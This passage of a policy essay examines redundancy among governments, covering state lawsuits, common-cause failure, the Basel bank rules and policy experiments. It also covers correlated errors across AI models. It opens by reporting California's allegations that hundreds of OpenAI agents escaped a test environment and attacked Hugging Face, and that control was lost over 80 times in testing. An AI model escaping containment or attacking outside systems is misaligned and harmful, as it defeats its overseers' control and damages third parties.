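The federal government resists strong regulation of AI, but state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, soon took up the case. In early August, 15 of them, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, wrote to tell OpenAI to keep all its records of the incident, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a lawsuit in San Francisco.

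California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only from Hugging Face. He argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI removes safeguards from models while experimenting with them and, in the preceding weeks, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped from the test environment. He also accuses the company of misleading the public about its precautions. He says OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

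Bonta is suing OpenAI under California's unfair business practice and public nuisance laws. He wants a judge to order changes in how the company works and to make it give up any profits from the practices at issue, as Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

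The break-in is not in dispute, since OpenAI announced it in July. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI was at fault and broke California law. Bonta makes his allegations "on information and belief", which means that he believes them but has not yet proved them. He also complains that OpenAI has refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knows of, so the company may still hold much of the relevant evidence.

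The case already shows that a state can challenge a leading AI company without waiting for the federal government. It is less clear whether a state can make such a company safer. A court order may come too late or apply too narrowly, and few states have as much influence over OpenAI as California, where it is based. The lawsuit also came after the attack, so at best it could prevent future ones.

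States are not fully separate jurisdictions either, because Congress can override many of their laws. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes a letter from 36 attorneys general to Congress opposing a moratorium on state AI laws. By passing such a moratorium, Congress could remove some of the backups to federal regulation.

*Redundancy*, a chapter on federations (Bednar, 2012), points out that a safeguard can punish too seldom, which invites abuse, or too often, which frustrates the federation's members. When fifty states can sue, it is more likely that at least one will challenge a dangerous practice, but also that one will challenge a harmless practice.

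### Why backups may do less or take more risk

Fifteen attorneys general signed the August letter, but a lawsuit costs far more than a letter, and each had some reason to leave the expense to another state. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this problem as the "volunteer's dilemma". Suppose that each of n governments gains v if at least one of them acts, and that acting costs c, which is less than v. A government on its own will always act. When there are several, each is tempted to wait for the others. In the equilibrium where all behave alike, each holds back with a probability q that makes acting and waiting equally attractive:

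q^(n − 1) = c/v.

The chance that nobody acts is then q^n, which equals (c/v)^(n/(n − 1)). If the burden of acting, c, is a fifth of the benefit, v, this chance is zero with one government, 4 per cent with two and 13 per cent with five. Adding governments makes failure more likely here, whereas p^n falls as n grows. The governments can escape the dilemma by agreeing in advance who will act, or one government may have so much at stake that it acts anyway.

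*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) models a political leader who decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies choose their own policies or levels of effort. Extra agencies can help the leader when the agencies do not share her aims, but they help less if even one agency has aims close to hers. In that case, several agencies may achieve less than one would alone, because each has an incentive to rely on the others. The leader may not need extra agencies if she can take the task away from one that disappoints her.

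Sovereign states have no such leader above them, so the results apply to them only loosely. Still, the results suggest that backups matter most when people cannot trust any available government, and when they cannot remove the one they have. A captured world state would meet both conditions.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan raised a similar objection to this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), warning that more guards could make the sites less secure. An extra guard might be working for the attackers. Guards might also shirk, each assuming that a colleague would deal with any trouble, or managers might take more risks because they felt well protected.

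Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, restated Sagan's example of shirking and tried other assumptions. A single guard has a 75 per cent chance of stopping an attack. In Sagan's version, each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied it by 0.85 for each addition. If e is the effectiveness of each guard, the chance that at least one of n guards succeeds is 1 − (1 − e)^n, which gives these results:

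| Guards | No shirking | Sagan's version | Bunn's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 99.98% | 0% | 91% |

In Sagan's version, security peaks at two guards and vanishes at six, while in Bunn's it rises higher and then declines slowly. If each added guard reduces the others' effectiveness by only 5 per cent, security climbs to nearly 100 per cent and stays there for every force size Bunn plotted. He considered his version, which multiplies the reductions, more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently do not find six guards useless. But there were no public data on how much guards shirk, so he proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already hold.

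Bunn agreed that guards, unlike mechanical parts, affect one another, but added that the effect can also be positive. Guards at some nuclear plants said that they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay and fight. Similarly, a small country that would not confront a powerful company or neighbour alone might do so alongside ten others. Nobody can test this with a mock attack, so the size of either effect among governments remains unknown. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but a simulation of guards does not show how large the effects are among governments.

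The best-known example of overcompensation is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. NASA knew the O-rings were unreliable, but each had a second one behind it, and no failure had ever breached both. Downer suggests that this false sense of security contributed to the decision to launch.

Governments have less reason than engineers to rely on a backup for their own survival, because a country that collapses into tyranny gains little from another country being well governed. They are more tempted to rely on one another when checking something that many countries will use. A small country's regulator can save money by accepting a drug or an AI system that a larger country has already approved. This works well unless the larger country is wrong. Then the smaller countries repeat its mistake, and their separate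 approvals mislead the public into thinking that several regulators have checked the product.

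## Independence: whether governments fail separately or together

The chance that all five governments fail is about one in three thousand only if their failures are independent, meaning that one government's failure makes another's no more likely. Their failures are not independent if a single cause can disable several supposedly separate governments at once, which is called a common-mode failure.

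*With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of the DC-10 airliner. It had three hydraulic lines so that it could lose one and keep working, but all three ran through the same part of the fuselage. An accident that destroyed this part cut them all.

Nuclear engineers call the failure of several components from one shared cause a common cause failure. *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992), a manual from the International Atomic Energy Agency, reports that most safety studies of that period had found such failures to be a significant part of the risk of core damage. Analysts look for them by listing what components have in common, such as a design, a manufacturer, a location or a maintenance procedure. They normally assume that fully diverse components will not fail from the same cause, but the manual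 warns that components of different design may contain identical parts. Likewise, a monarchy and a republic may have very different constitutions but share banking rules or computer systems.

### The shared-cause formula

Suppose that each of n jurisdictions has a probability p of failing, and that a fraction b of this probability comes from a single cause that strikes them all. The chance that all of them fail is then about

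b × p + ((1 − b) × p)^n.

The term b × p is the chance that the shared cause occurs, and the rest of the formula is the chance that every jurisdiction fails for its own reasons. With p = 0.2, n = 5 and b = 0.25, the shared cause contributes 0.05 and the separate failures contribute 0.00008. The total is about 0.05, compared with 0.0003 under full independence.

| Jurisdictions | Chance that all fail, no shared cause | Chance that all fail, a quarter of the risk shared |
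|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.0% |

Adding a second and a third jurisdiction still reduces the risk a great deal, but adding more reduces it by almost nothing. With five jurisdictions, halving b would cut the risk to about 2.5 per cent, while doubling the number of jurisdictions to ten would leave it at 5 per cent.

*Common Cause Failures* (2005), a set of lecture notes on data centres, applies what engineers call the beta-factor method to ten components that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing. If just a hundredth of that chance comes from a shared cause, the probability of losing all ten rises from 10^−20 to about 10^−4. The notes also rate common design flaws as harder to anticipate than storms and earthquakes.

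The formula is crude because a shared cause may affect eight governments and miss two, and nobody has measured b for governments. But b can hardly be zero, since people make the same mistakes even when they never speak to one another. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. In a million random tests, 23 of the 27 programs were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, yet eight programs failed together on some tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that two or more programs failed on 1,255 tests, compared with the 127 expected if the programs had failed independently.

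Knight and Leveson had expected this, because some parts of a problem are harder than others and people tend to make mistakes on the same parts. Governments facing an unfamiliar technology may do the same, so separating them completely would not make their failures independent.

### The Basel rules and the crisis of 2008

Governments deliberately agreed on a shared rule for bank capital. A bank's capital is roughly the money its owners have at stake, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders suffer. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors, set a common minimum of 8 per cent of a bank's assets, weighted by how risky each kind of asset seemed.

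In *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, Romano (2019) argues that these weights steered banks worldwide towards the same investment. A bank needed $80 of capital to lend $1,000 to a business and $40 to lend it to a home buyer. Once regulators allowed banks to rely on credit ratings, a bank needed only $16 to hold $1,000 of well-rated mortgage-backed securities, which are claims on the payments from a pool of home loans. The $40 of capital required for a $1,000 mortgage could therefore support $2,500 of these securities.

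The low weight for mortgages made some sense in the 1980s, when lenders gave them mainly to people with good credit. By the mid-2000s lenders were also making "subprime" loans to people with poor credit, who could repay only if house prices kept rising. Rating agencies gave securities containing these loans the same high grades, so banks could earn more on them without holding more capital.

Many banks financed the securities through asset-backed commercial paper, short-term debt that they had to keep renewing. In January 2007, $1.2 trillion of it was outstanding, and nearly half of the sponsors were institutions outside the United States. Foreign banks sponsored $412 billion of the $714 billion in dollar-denominated paper that commercial banks sponsored. When American borrowers began to default, investors could not tell which banks held the bad loans, so they stopped renewing the debt. Banks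 had to sell similar assets at the same time, partly because regulators had encouraged them to use similar risk models, and the falling prices weakened even banks that had sold nothing. Romano thinks the damage might otherwise have stayed largely within American banks.

Her strongest evidence is a comparison with investors that did not have to follow the Basel rules. On average, banks held more mortgage-backed securities than insurers, pension funds, mutual funds or hedge funds did, and concentrated more heavily on them. This fits her explanation, but banks, unlike the other investors, also created many of the securities and held them until they found buyers.

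The Committee was slow to correct the rules because it works by consensus. *Faulty Basel* (Levinson 2010) reports that the Committee's second accord took from 1998 to 2004 and that its membership had grown from 12 in the 1970s to 27. Members also protected their own banks. Romano notes that the definition of capital came to include doubtful items that mattered especially to Japanese, American, French or German banks. She suggests that knowing how hard a revision would be may have discouraged regulators from reconsidering the weights when subprime lending grew.

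Romano would keep the Basel framework but let countries depart from it. In her earlier article, *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, she proposes that a country submit its alternative to the other members for review. They would monitor the effects of any alternative they approved and disallow it if it increased risk to the world's financial system. A country might, for example, replace the risk weights with a simple limit on a bank's total borrowing relative to its capital. This proposal is close to having common minimum rules with diversity above them. Its weakness is that regulators who hold the prevailing view would review the alternatives, and they would have to judge in calm years whether an unusual rule was dangerous.

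Romano also accepts that some uniform rules are fairly harmless. A limit on total borrowing treats every asset alike, so it would not push banks towards the same investment even if every country adopted it. AI rules may differ in the same way. A worldwide ban on one dangerous activity would leave developers many ways to comply. But if every government rewarded companies for passing the same safety test, developers would all build systems to pass it and might all overlook any dangers the test did not detect.

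### How much separate governments contributed

Basel set a minimum, so any government could have been stricter. Canada also capped its banks' total borrowing, and no Canadian bank failed. Romano acknowledges that American regulators could have demanded more capital against subprime mortgages. They did not, partly because both political parties wanted more people to own homes. Many of the loans came from specialised lenders that individual states regulated. Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns were investment banks rather than commercial banks.

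Competition between regulators weakened supervision in some places. In 2007 Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, switched from one federal supervisor to another with a reputation for leniency. Worry about similar competition between countries had earlier led to the Basel rules. As Levinson recounts, when Congress pressed for more capital in 1983, American banks objected that they would lose business to Japanese rivals, whose regulators let them hold very little. Governments that compete for the same companies can therefore all become too lenient, even if no treaty requires it.

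Levinson doubts that such a race to the bottom is common, because a bank's large customers care how well its regulators watch it. He would give each country responsibility for the banks operating inside its borders. But his own examples include Iceland, whose regulators let its banks take deposits from British and Dutch savers and whose government then refused to repay the savers. He also praises Spain for departing from the Basel norms and making banks build up extra reserves in good years. Spain's largest banks came through the crisis comparatively well, but in 2012, two years after he wrote, the country needed European money to rescue several of its savings banks.

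The Basel rules probably helped to concentrate banks' holdings in one asset. The governments concerned were legally free to demand more of banks than the rules did, but that freedom gave them no reason to do so, and most chose not to.

Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, explain why banks become alike even without a common rule. A government can let one bank fail but will rescue a large number that fail together, and a manager who loses money along with everyone else keeps his job. They propose that banks whose results closely track the rest of the industry's should hold more capital. Politicians may have similar protection, since voters are likely to forgive a mistake that every other country made. However, only an authority above governments could penalize them for resembling one another.

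### What makes governments alike without a treaty

Robin Hanson, discussing on Overcoming Bias whether a world government would rot, argues that governments' policies have already converged strongly, though informally, in areas from medicine and schools to aviation and nuclear power. He attributes this to an increasingly integrated international community of officials and experts who are reluctant to depart far from its consensus. Hanson offers this as a plausible explanation rather than a finding, but there is some evidence that governments imitate one another. Sebhatu and colleagues (2020) found that governments of rich countries largely followed one another in adopting covid restrictions.

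Reputation has a similar effect. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) describes it as puzzling that so many governments adopt the Basel standards, which a few regulators from the largest financial centres designed in private. Levinson suggests that supervisors in emerging economies want to prove themselves as capable as those in rich countries. A country that copies a standard it did not help write may have trouble noticing its flaws.

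The European Union spreads its rules through the size of its market. A company that must meet them to sell in Europe may find it cheaper to make one product for the whole world. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". Other governments also use European laws as models, as Brazil did with the EU's data protection law. An error in an EU rule on AI could therefore spread to countries that never voted on it. Those countries could still pass different laws, so this influence is weaker than a binding regime.

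Governments also depend on the same technology suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run more than half of the world's commercial cloud computing, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the most advanced chips. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and public services in many countries on the same day. China largely escaped because few organisations there used CrowdStrike's software. Its different political system would not have protected it if more of them had.

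Trade in surveillance technology could help many governments become repressive at the same time. Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import facial-recognition AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They found no such pattern in AI exports from the United States. The imports also coincided with a decline in the quality of political institutions. The technology may not have caused this, since a government that already planned to suppress its opponents would have had more reason to buy it. But if the technology does make repression easier, it does so for many rulers in the same years, so the risk of tyranny in one country is no longer independent of the risk in others. The result would still be many tyrannies, possibly hostile to one another,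 rather than a single worldwide one.

### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

Governments that take advice from AI systems could acquire a new shared source of error. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, models employers who rank applicants using either their own judgement or a common algorithm. It shows that employers may hire worse people overall when they all use the algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any single employer. An employer whose first choice has gone elsewhere benefits from an independent opinion of the remaining candidates, which a shared ranking cannot provide. Yet each employer may do better by using the algorithm, whatever the others do. Similarly, each government may be right to want the most accurate model, even if all of them would be safer using a variety of models.

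The danger would be smaller if models from different companies made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Errors coincided more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

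In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a later study, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was correct on 84 per cent of the questions, compared with 91 per cent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on all but five questions, but nobody could tell which model was right without already knowing the law. Five shared failures are still far more than independent errors would produce, since multiplying the models' error rates gives less than one chance in a million of even one. Several of the five questions were unclear or referred to a document the models had not seen, which is the kind of shared difficulty Knight and Leveson described.

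The effect of correlation on a group's judgement has a simple formula. If n forecasters are equally good and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is r, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. As n grows, this number approaches 1/r and never exceeds it. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Copies of one model should be alike, but *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between three different models, which makes all three together worth little more than one. If 190 governments' judgements had a correlation of only 0.1, they would be worth about ten independent ones, and at 0.5 about two.

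*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that how much of this agreement counts as monoculture depends on what researchers assume independent models would have done, and different reasonable assumptions can give different answers. Two models may choose the same wrong answer because they learned from similar data or because the question is misleading. The cause matters little to a government that wants a second opinion, since both models are wrong either way. It matters more for the remedy, because training models differently would not make a misleading question clearer.

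Some pairs of models share fewer errors than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared how 38 models write by measuring how much one text helps to compress another. They then counted the models' shared wrong answers, beyond what chance would produce, on ten unrelated sets of questions. The pairs that wrote least alike had about half as much excess agreement as the pairs that wrote most alike. A government could use such a test to choose a second model as an adviser, which would be better than assuming that another company's model is independent. Tieman and Markou have not yet shown that choosing models this way makes a group of them more reliable.

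Backups can be worth having even when their failures are correlated. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems in place of students. Of the 48 programs that passed an entrance test, two or more failed on the same test in 429 of a million tests, when independence predicted about 115. A single program failed on 387 tests on average, but when three programs voted, the average fell to 131. Voting helped because, on most inputs where one program failed, the other two were right. It did not help with Colombian law, where many models shared the same misconception.

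### If most governments use three suppliers

Suppose that 190 governments use AI from three companies to draft laws, advise ministers and direct the police. If officials always followed the AI's recommendations, there would in effect be three decision-makers. If each had a 20 per cent chance of failure, the chance of all three failing would be 0.8 per cent if their failures were independent and 5.3 per cent if a quarter of the risk were shared. Nobody has tested whether the correlation in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* also holds for political judgements, but if it did, three decision-makers would be little safer than one. If officials instead treated AI as one adviser among many and often overruled it, there would be almost as many independent governments as before.

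The danger is greater with emergency advice than with drafting laws. Drafting a law usually takes months, and legislators, courts and opponents have time to find mistakes, though they may not notice what every draft leaves out. In an emergency, ministers in dozens of capitals might put the same question to the same few models within hours, receive similar answers, and take each other's agreement as confirmation. They could not necessarily tell from a model's confidence that its answer was wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small exploratory test, found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave some of the same wrong answers, and gave them consistently when asked repeatedly.

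In policing and border control, several countries could make the same error about the same person. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers choosing independently, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a language model picked at random, about 20 per cent got none. If border agencies screened refugees in a similar way, someone wrongly rejected by one country would probably be rejected by others too, and having many countries to apply to would help that person much less.

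Kim and colleagues found that a model judging other models' answers tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks their mistakes as correct whenever it would have made the same ones. A regulator that used one company's model to inspect another company's system could therefore miss faults the two share.

Besides making honest errors, a supplier can be a target for capture. An executive, an intruder or the supplier's own government might secretly alter a model to favour certain people, and the change would reach every client country at once. A government can protect itself from later tampering, and from being cut off by the supplier, by running its own copy of the model on its own computers. The copy would still contain any flaw or hidden bias present when the government obtained it. To catch such problems, and to carry on without the model if necessary, the government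 would need officials who can still do the work themselves.

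## Experimentation: learning from different rules in different places

Differences between governments limit the damage from a shared mistake, and they can also help people find out which policies work. Supporters of federalism usually make this second argument by quoting Louis Brandeis, a justice of the US Supreme Court. In 1932 the Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to make and sell ice, which the state could refuse if existing firms already met the demand. Brandeis dissented, and the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann (1932)* quotes his argument that a brave state may serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

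Not every state law meets the condition in that last phrase. Oklahoma's ice licensing law came close, since Oklahomans would have paid any higher prices and their legislature could have repealed it. Gerken and Dawson's *Living Under Someone Else's Law* gives the example of Vermont, which required labels on genetically modified food even from producers with no facilities in the state. General Mills found it too expensive to make separate packaging for Vermont, so it labelled its products across the country, and shoppers elsewhere got a policy that their own states had not chosen. Weeks after the Vermont law took effect in 2016, Congress replaced it with a national standard, before anyone could learn much from the trial.

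*Should Ice-making Be a Regulated Utility?*, on the blog Knowledge Problem, raises the different objection that Oklahoma's experiment stopped private businesses from running their own. As with thalidomide, evidence about a forbidden practice has to come from places that allow it.

Governments can learn from one another's policies to the extent that:

- their policies differ in practice as well as on paper;
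- somebody can measure the results while they are still useful;
- the places are similar enough that the policy, and not something else, explains the difference in results;
- governments adopt what worked elsewhere and drop what failed;
- the harm from a failed trial stays local, and the government can undo it.

The departures from gold in the 1930s met most of these conditions, though their effects did not stay local.

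Manor (2023), in *Essays on the Epistemology of Polycentricity and Democracy*, argues that people who value many jurisdictions for the sake of freedom want communities to form and change as their members like, while those who value them for the sake of knowledge need something different. Good experiments require planned variation and controls, so somebody has to coordinate who tries what. Manor adds that uncoordinated variety can still benefit knowledge in one way, because people living under different institutions may come to think differently and so notice different solutions.

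### Why governments leave experiments to others

In *Risk Taking and Reelection*, Rose-Ackerman (1980) questioned whether federalism promotes innovation. A government that can copy its neighbours' successes has less reason to take risks itself, and governments that do experiment may waste effort by repeating one another's experiments.

Suppose two identical states, A and B, can each try a new policy. A trial has an even chance of success and lowers that state's payoff by 0.3, while a successful policy raises the payoff of any state that adopts it by 1. A state on its own would run the trial, since its average gain is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If both states run trials, each ends up with a working policy unless both trials fail, so each gains 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45 on average. But if A expects B to run a trial, A does better by waiting, because it can copy B's policy if it succeeds, for an average gain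 of 0.5, without running a trial itself.

| | B tries | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A tries | A gains 0.45, B gains 0.45 | A gains 0.20, B gains 0.50 |
| A waits | A gains 0.50, B gains 0.20 | neither gains |

If the states settle on a single trial, they gain 0.7 in total, whereas two trials would give them 0.9. In general, let p be a trial's chance of success and k its cost. A second trial helps the state that runs it only if it succeeds and the other fails, which has probability p(1 − p). The second state therefore waits whenever k is greater than p(1 − p). Yet the second trial benefits the pair as long as k is less than 2p(1 − p), because both states gain from a success. Here k is 0.3, which lies between the two limits of 0.25 and 0.5.

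Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, built a model in which governments also choose what kind of policy to try. Two states might want different versions of a health reform, one closer to the free market than the other, so a state that copies its neighbour gets a policy that does not quite suit it. Call the loss from this poor fit m. A state's own trial now has a second benefit, because if both trials succeed it can keep the version it prefers. The state will run its own trial if

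p(1 − p) + p² × m ≥ k.

With the numbers above, both states experiment once m reaches 0.2. Each then gains 0.4, for a total of 0.8. Identical states could get a total of 0.9 if they cooperated, but they get only 0.7 when one leaves the experimenting to the other. Moderately different states can therefore learn more from one another than identical ones do.

If m is a little below 0.2 in the model, each state may deliberately choose a version that its neighbour will dislike, even though it also likes that version less itself, to push the neighbour into running its own trial. Few ministers seem likely to plan this. It is more plausible that no government has much reason to design its trials so that others can use the results.

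Callander and Harstad's remedy is a central authority that lets the states experiment first and later imposes one policy on all of them. This sets up a tournament in which each state wants its own policy to win, and so has a reason to choose one that others could accept. The prospect of a single later policy strengthens the incentive to experiment if trials are more likely to fail than to succeed, and weakens it if they are more likely to succeed. At even odds, as in the example, it makes no difference. The drawback is that some states must eventually give up a policy that was working for them. Sovereign countries have no such authority above them, although some may pass laws early in the hope that others will adopt those laws as a standard.

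Elections also affect which politicians experiment with policy. Bernecker, Boyer and Gathmann, in *The Role of Electoral Incentives for Policy Innovation*, studied American governors in the years around the welfare reform of 1996. Governors with strong electoral support experimented less than those with little, and governors who could not run again experimented more than those seeking re-election. The second finding fits the idea that the risk of losing office discourages experiments, though the first suggests that a politician with weak support may gamble.

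### Whether one government could run the trials itself

Brandeis seems to have assumed that a national government must try a policy on the whole country at once. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, reply that centralised governments often test policies locally. A 2003 survey counted well over a hundred British pilot schemes in the previous five years, including one that paid teenagers in 15 areas to stay in school. Even in the Soviet Union, Georgia's leaders had permission in the 1970s to try Hungarian-style farm management, which Moscow later adopted nationwide.

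In Cai and Treisman's model, candidates compete for votes by promising either policy trials or familiar policies. Local governments experiment too little because each hopes to copy the others, and those that do experiment tend to pick the same promising idea. A central government gains from discoveries in several districts, so it runs more trials and more varied ones. It may run too many, because a national candidate can win without every district and so can place risky trials in districts that will vote for someone else. The model assumes that central and local politicians are equally competent and equally answerable to voters, which is a generous assumption for a world government.

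The reply still removes much of the case for separate jurisdictions, since a world government could test one rule in Chile and another in Kenya. But it would be unlikely to test whether its own main policy was a mistake. Central bankers committed to the gold standard, for example, would have been very unlikely to choose Britain in 1931 as a place to try abandoning gold.

### Policy trials in China

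China has run what may be the largest programme of policy trials in recent history. Central ministries test a policy in a few "experimentation points", sometimes over several rounds, before deciding whether to adopt it nationally. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) used 19,812 government documents to trace 633 of these trials between 1980 and 2020. About 54 per cent became national policy. Many scholars give the trials some of the credit for China's economic rise.

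The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency that oversees many of the trials, says that test sites should be fairly representative of the country. For each experiment, Wang and Yang compared average incomes in the chosen places with those elsewhere. The test sites were richer in 80.7 per cent of experiments, where random choice would give about half. The difference between test sites and other places was statistically significant in 50.5 per cent of experiments, compared with the 10 per cent or so expected under random choice. Carbon trading, for example, began in five large cities and two provinces, all among the most developed in China, and went national in 2021 after a single round of trials. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the bias to politics. Officials with good promotion prospects were keener to take part, and patronage influenced which places ministers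 picked.

Local politicians also tried unusually hard during trials, when the central government was watching. Local governments spent almost 5 per cent more on the policy area being tested, but did not repeat the increase when the policy spread to the whole country. A trial could therefore succeed because of extra money and effort that local governments would not provide later.

A careful central government could correct for all this, but Wang and Yang found signs that Beijing did not fully do so. A policy was more likely to become national if its test site received a windfall from land sales, even though the windfall had nothing to do with the policy's merits. Once policies became national, places resembling the test sites benefited most. The records leave out local initiatives that never won central approval, so they can't be used to tell what Chinese towns might have discovered without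 Beijing choosing the experiments.

A global regime that ran its own trials would have similar problems if provincial officials depended on it for promotion. Independent governments do not compete for promotion, but they also like to present their policies as successes, and no planning agency can make them publish embarrassing results.

### How policies spread among American states

The American states, which Brandeis described as laboratories, avoid some of the bias seen in China. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, followed 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020 and found that larger and richer states were no more likely than others to adopt a policy first. The weakness is in how states later decide which policies to copy.

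For each year and policy, DellaVigna and Kim estimated how much a state's chance of adopting the policy depended on which states already had it. They compared the influence of nearby states, states with similar populations and economies, states that voted alike, and states under the same party's control. Until about 2000, location was the best predictor. In the 1970s, a state's odds of adopting a policy in a given year were about 43 per cent higher if the policy had spread among its neighbours far more than chance would explain, and about 11 per cent higher if it had spread that much among states that voted alike. By the 2010s, the increases were 52 per cent for neighbours and 62 per cent for states that voted alike. Where one party held the governorship and both legislative houses, earlier adoption by states under the same party raised the odds by about 90 per cent.

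Neighbours may copy each other because they learn from results, compete, or have similar needs, and the data cannot separate these reasons. But the later pattern is difficult to explain as learning. When DellaVigna and Kim controlled for voters' opinions and migration between states, the influence of party control hardly changed. They also found that, among policies whose effects economists had measured, party now matters for effective and ineffective ones alike.

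When Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, began in 1966, a state's politics did not predict how soon the state joined. From 2014 states could expand the programme at almost no cost to themselves, because the federal government paid the whole bill for newly eligible people at first and 90 per cent of it later. Republican states generally expanded it late or not at all, even though a larger share of their residents would have benefited.

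DellaVigna and Kim also found that when one party took full control of a state between 1990 and 2020, the yearly chance of adopting a policy that leaned the party's way rose by about 2 percentage points relative to policies leaning the other way. They found no such effect between 1950 and 1989. States also adopt policies faster now, which leaves less time to see how a policy turned out elsewhere. If states mostly follow their party, the country is running something closer to two large experiments than fifty separate ones, and each side has political reasons to ignore the other's results.

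### Whether Europe's division helped it advance

Hume and Gibbon thought Europe had gained from being divided, and later writers built a theory of economic history on the idea. The favourite example of these later writers is Christopher Columbus. In the 1480s the king of Portugal refused to pay for his voyage, and the Spanish monarchs also turned him down before they agreed in 1492. Meanwhile his brother sought money in England and France. Jared Diamond, in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), contrasts this with China, where the court ended the ocean voyages of the early fifteenth century and there was no rival ruler to resume them.

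If each of five royal courts independently has a 20 per cent chance of backing a proposal, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 per cent. But the proposal may still be a bad one. The royal advisers who rejected Columbus correctly thought he had badly underestimated the distance to Asia. His figure was less than a quarter of the true one, and he and his crew survived because a continent unknown to them lay in the way. The people who lived there bore the worst consequences, so even this favourite example fails Brandeis's condition that an experiment not put outsiders at risk. Having many possible sponsors also makes it more likely that somebody will fund a reckless project, which is one reason to fear regulatory havens.

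*The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama, Lin and Sng, 2023) tested Diamond's argument that geography explains why Europe stayed divided while China repeatedly united. It divided the map into small cells, each beginning as an independent state, and simulated wars between neighbours. States with more productive land were stronger, while mountains and seas made conquest harder. In the simulations, China tended to unite and Europe to stay divided. Either terrain or the location of good farmland was enough to produce this result, the latter because northern China has a large fertile core from which one state could dominate the rest. The simulation fits Africa and the Americas less well.

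Fernández-Villaverde and his co-authors explain where political division came from, but that does not establish that division caused progress. Europe had many rulers for about a thousand years before it pulled ahead of China. India was often divided too, but industrialisation did not begin there. China produced printing, gunpowder and the compass, some of them in periods of unity. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that Europe benefited from division because its scholars belonged to one community, which exchanged letters and books across borders. A thinker in trouble could move, and a banned book could be printed abroad. On that account, Europe gained from having both separate governments and a shared intellectual life, and either alone might have achieved much less.

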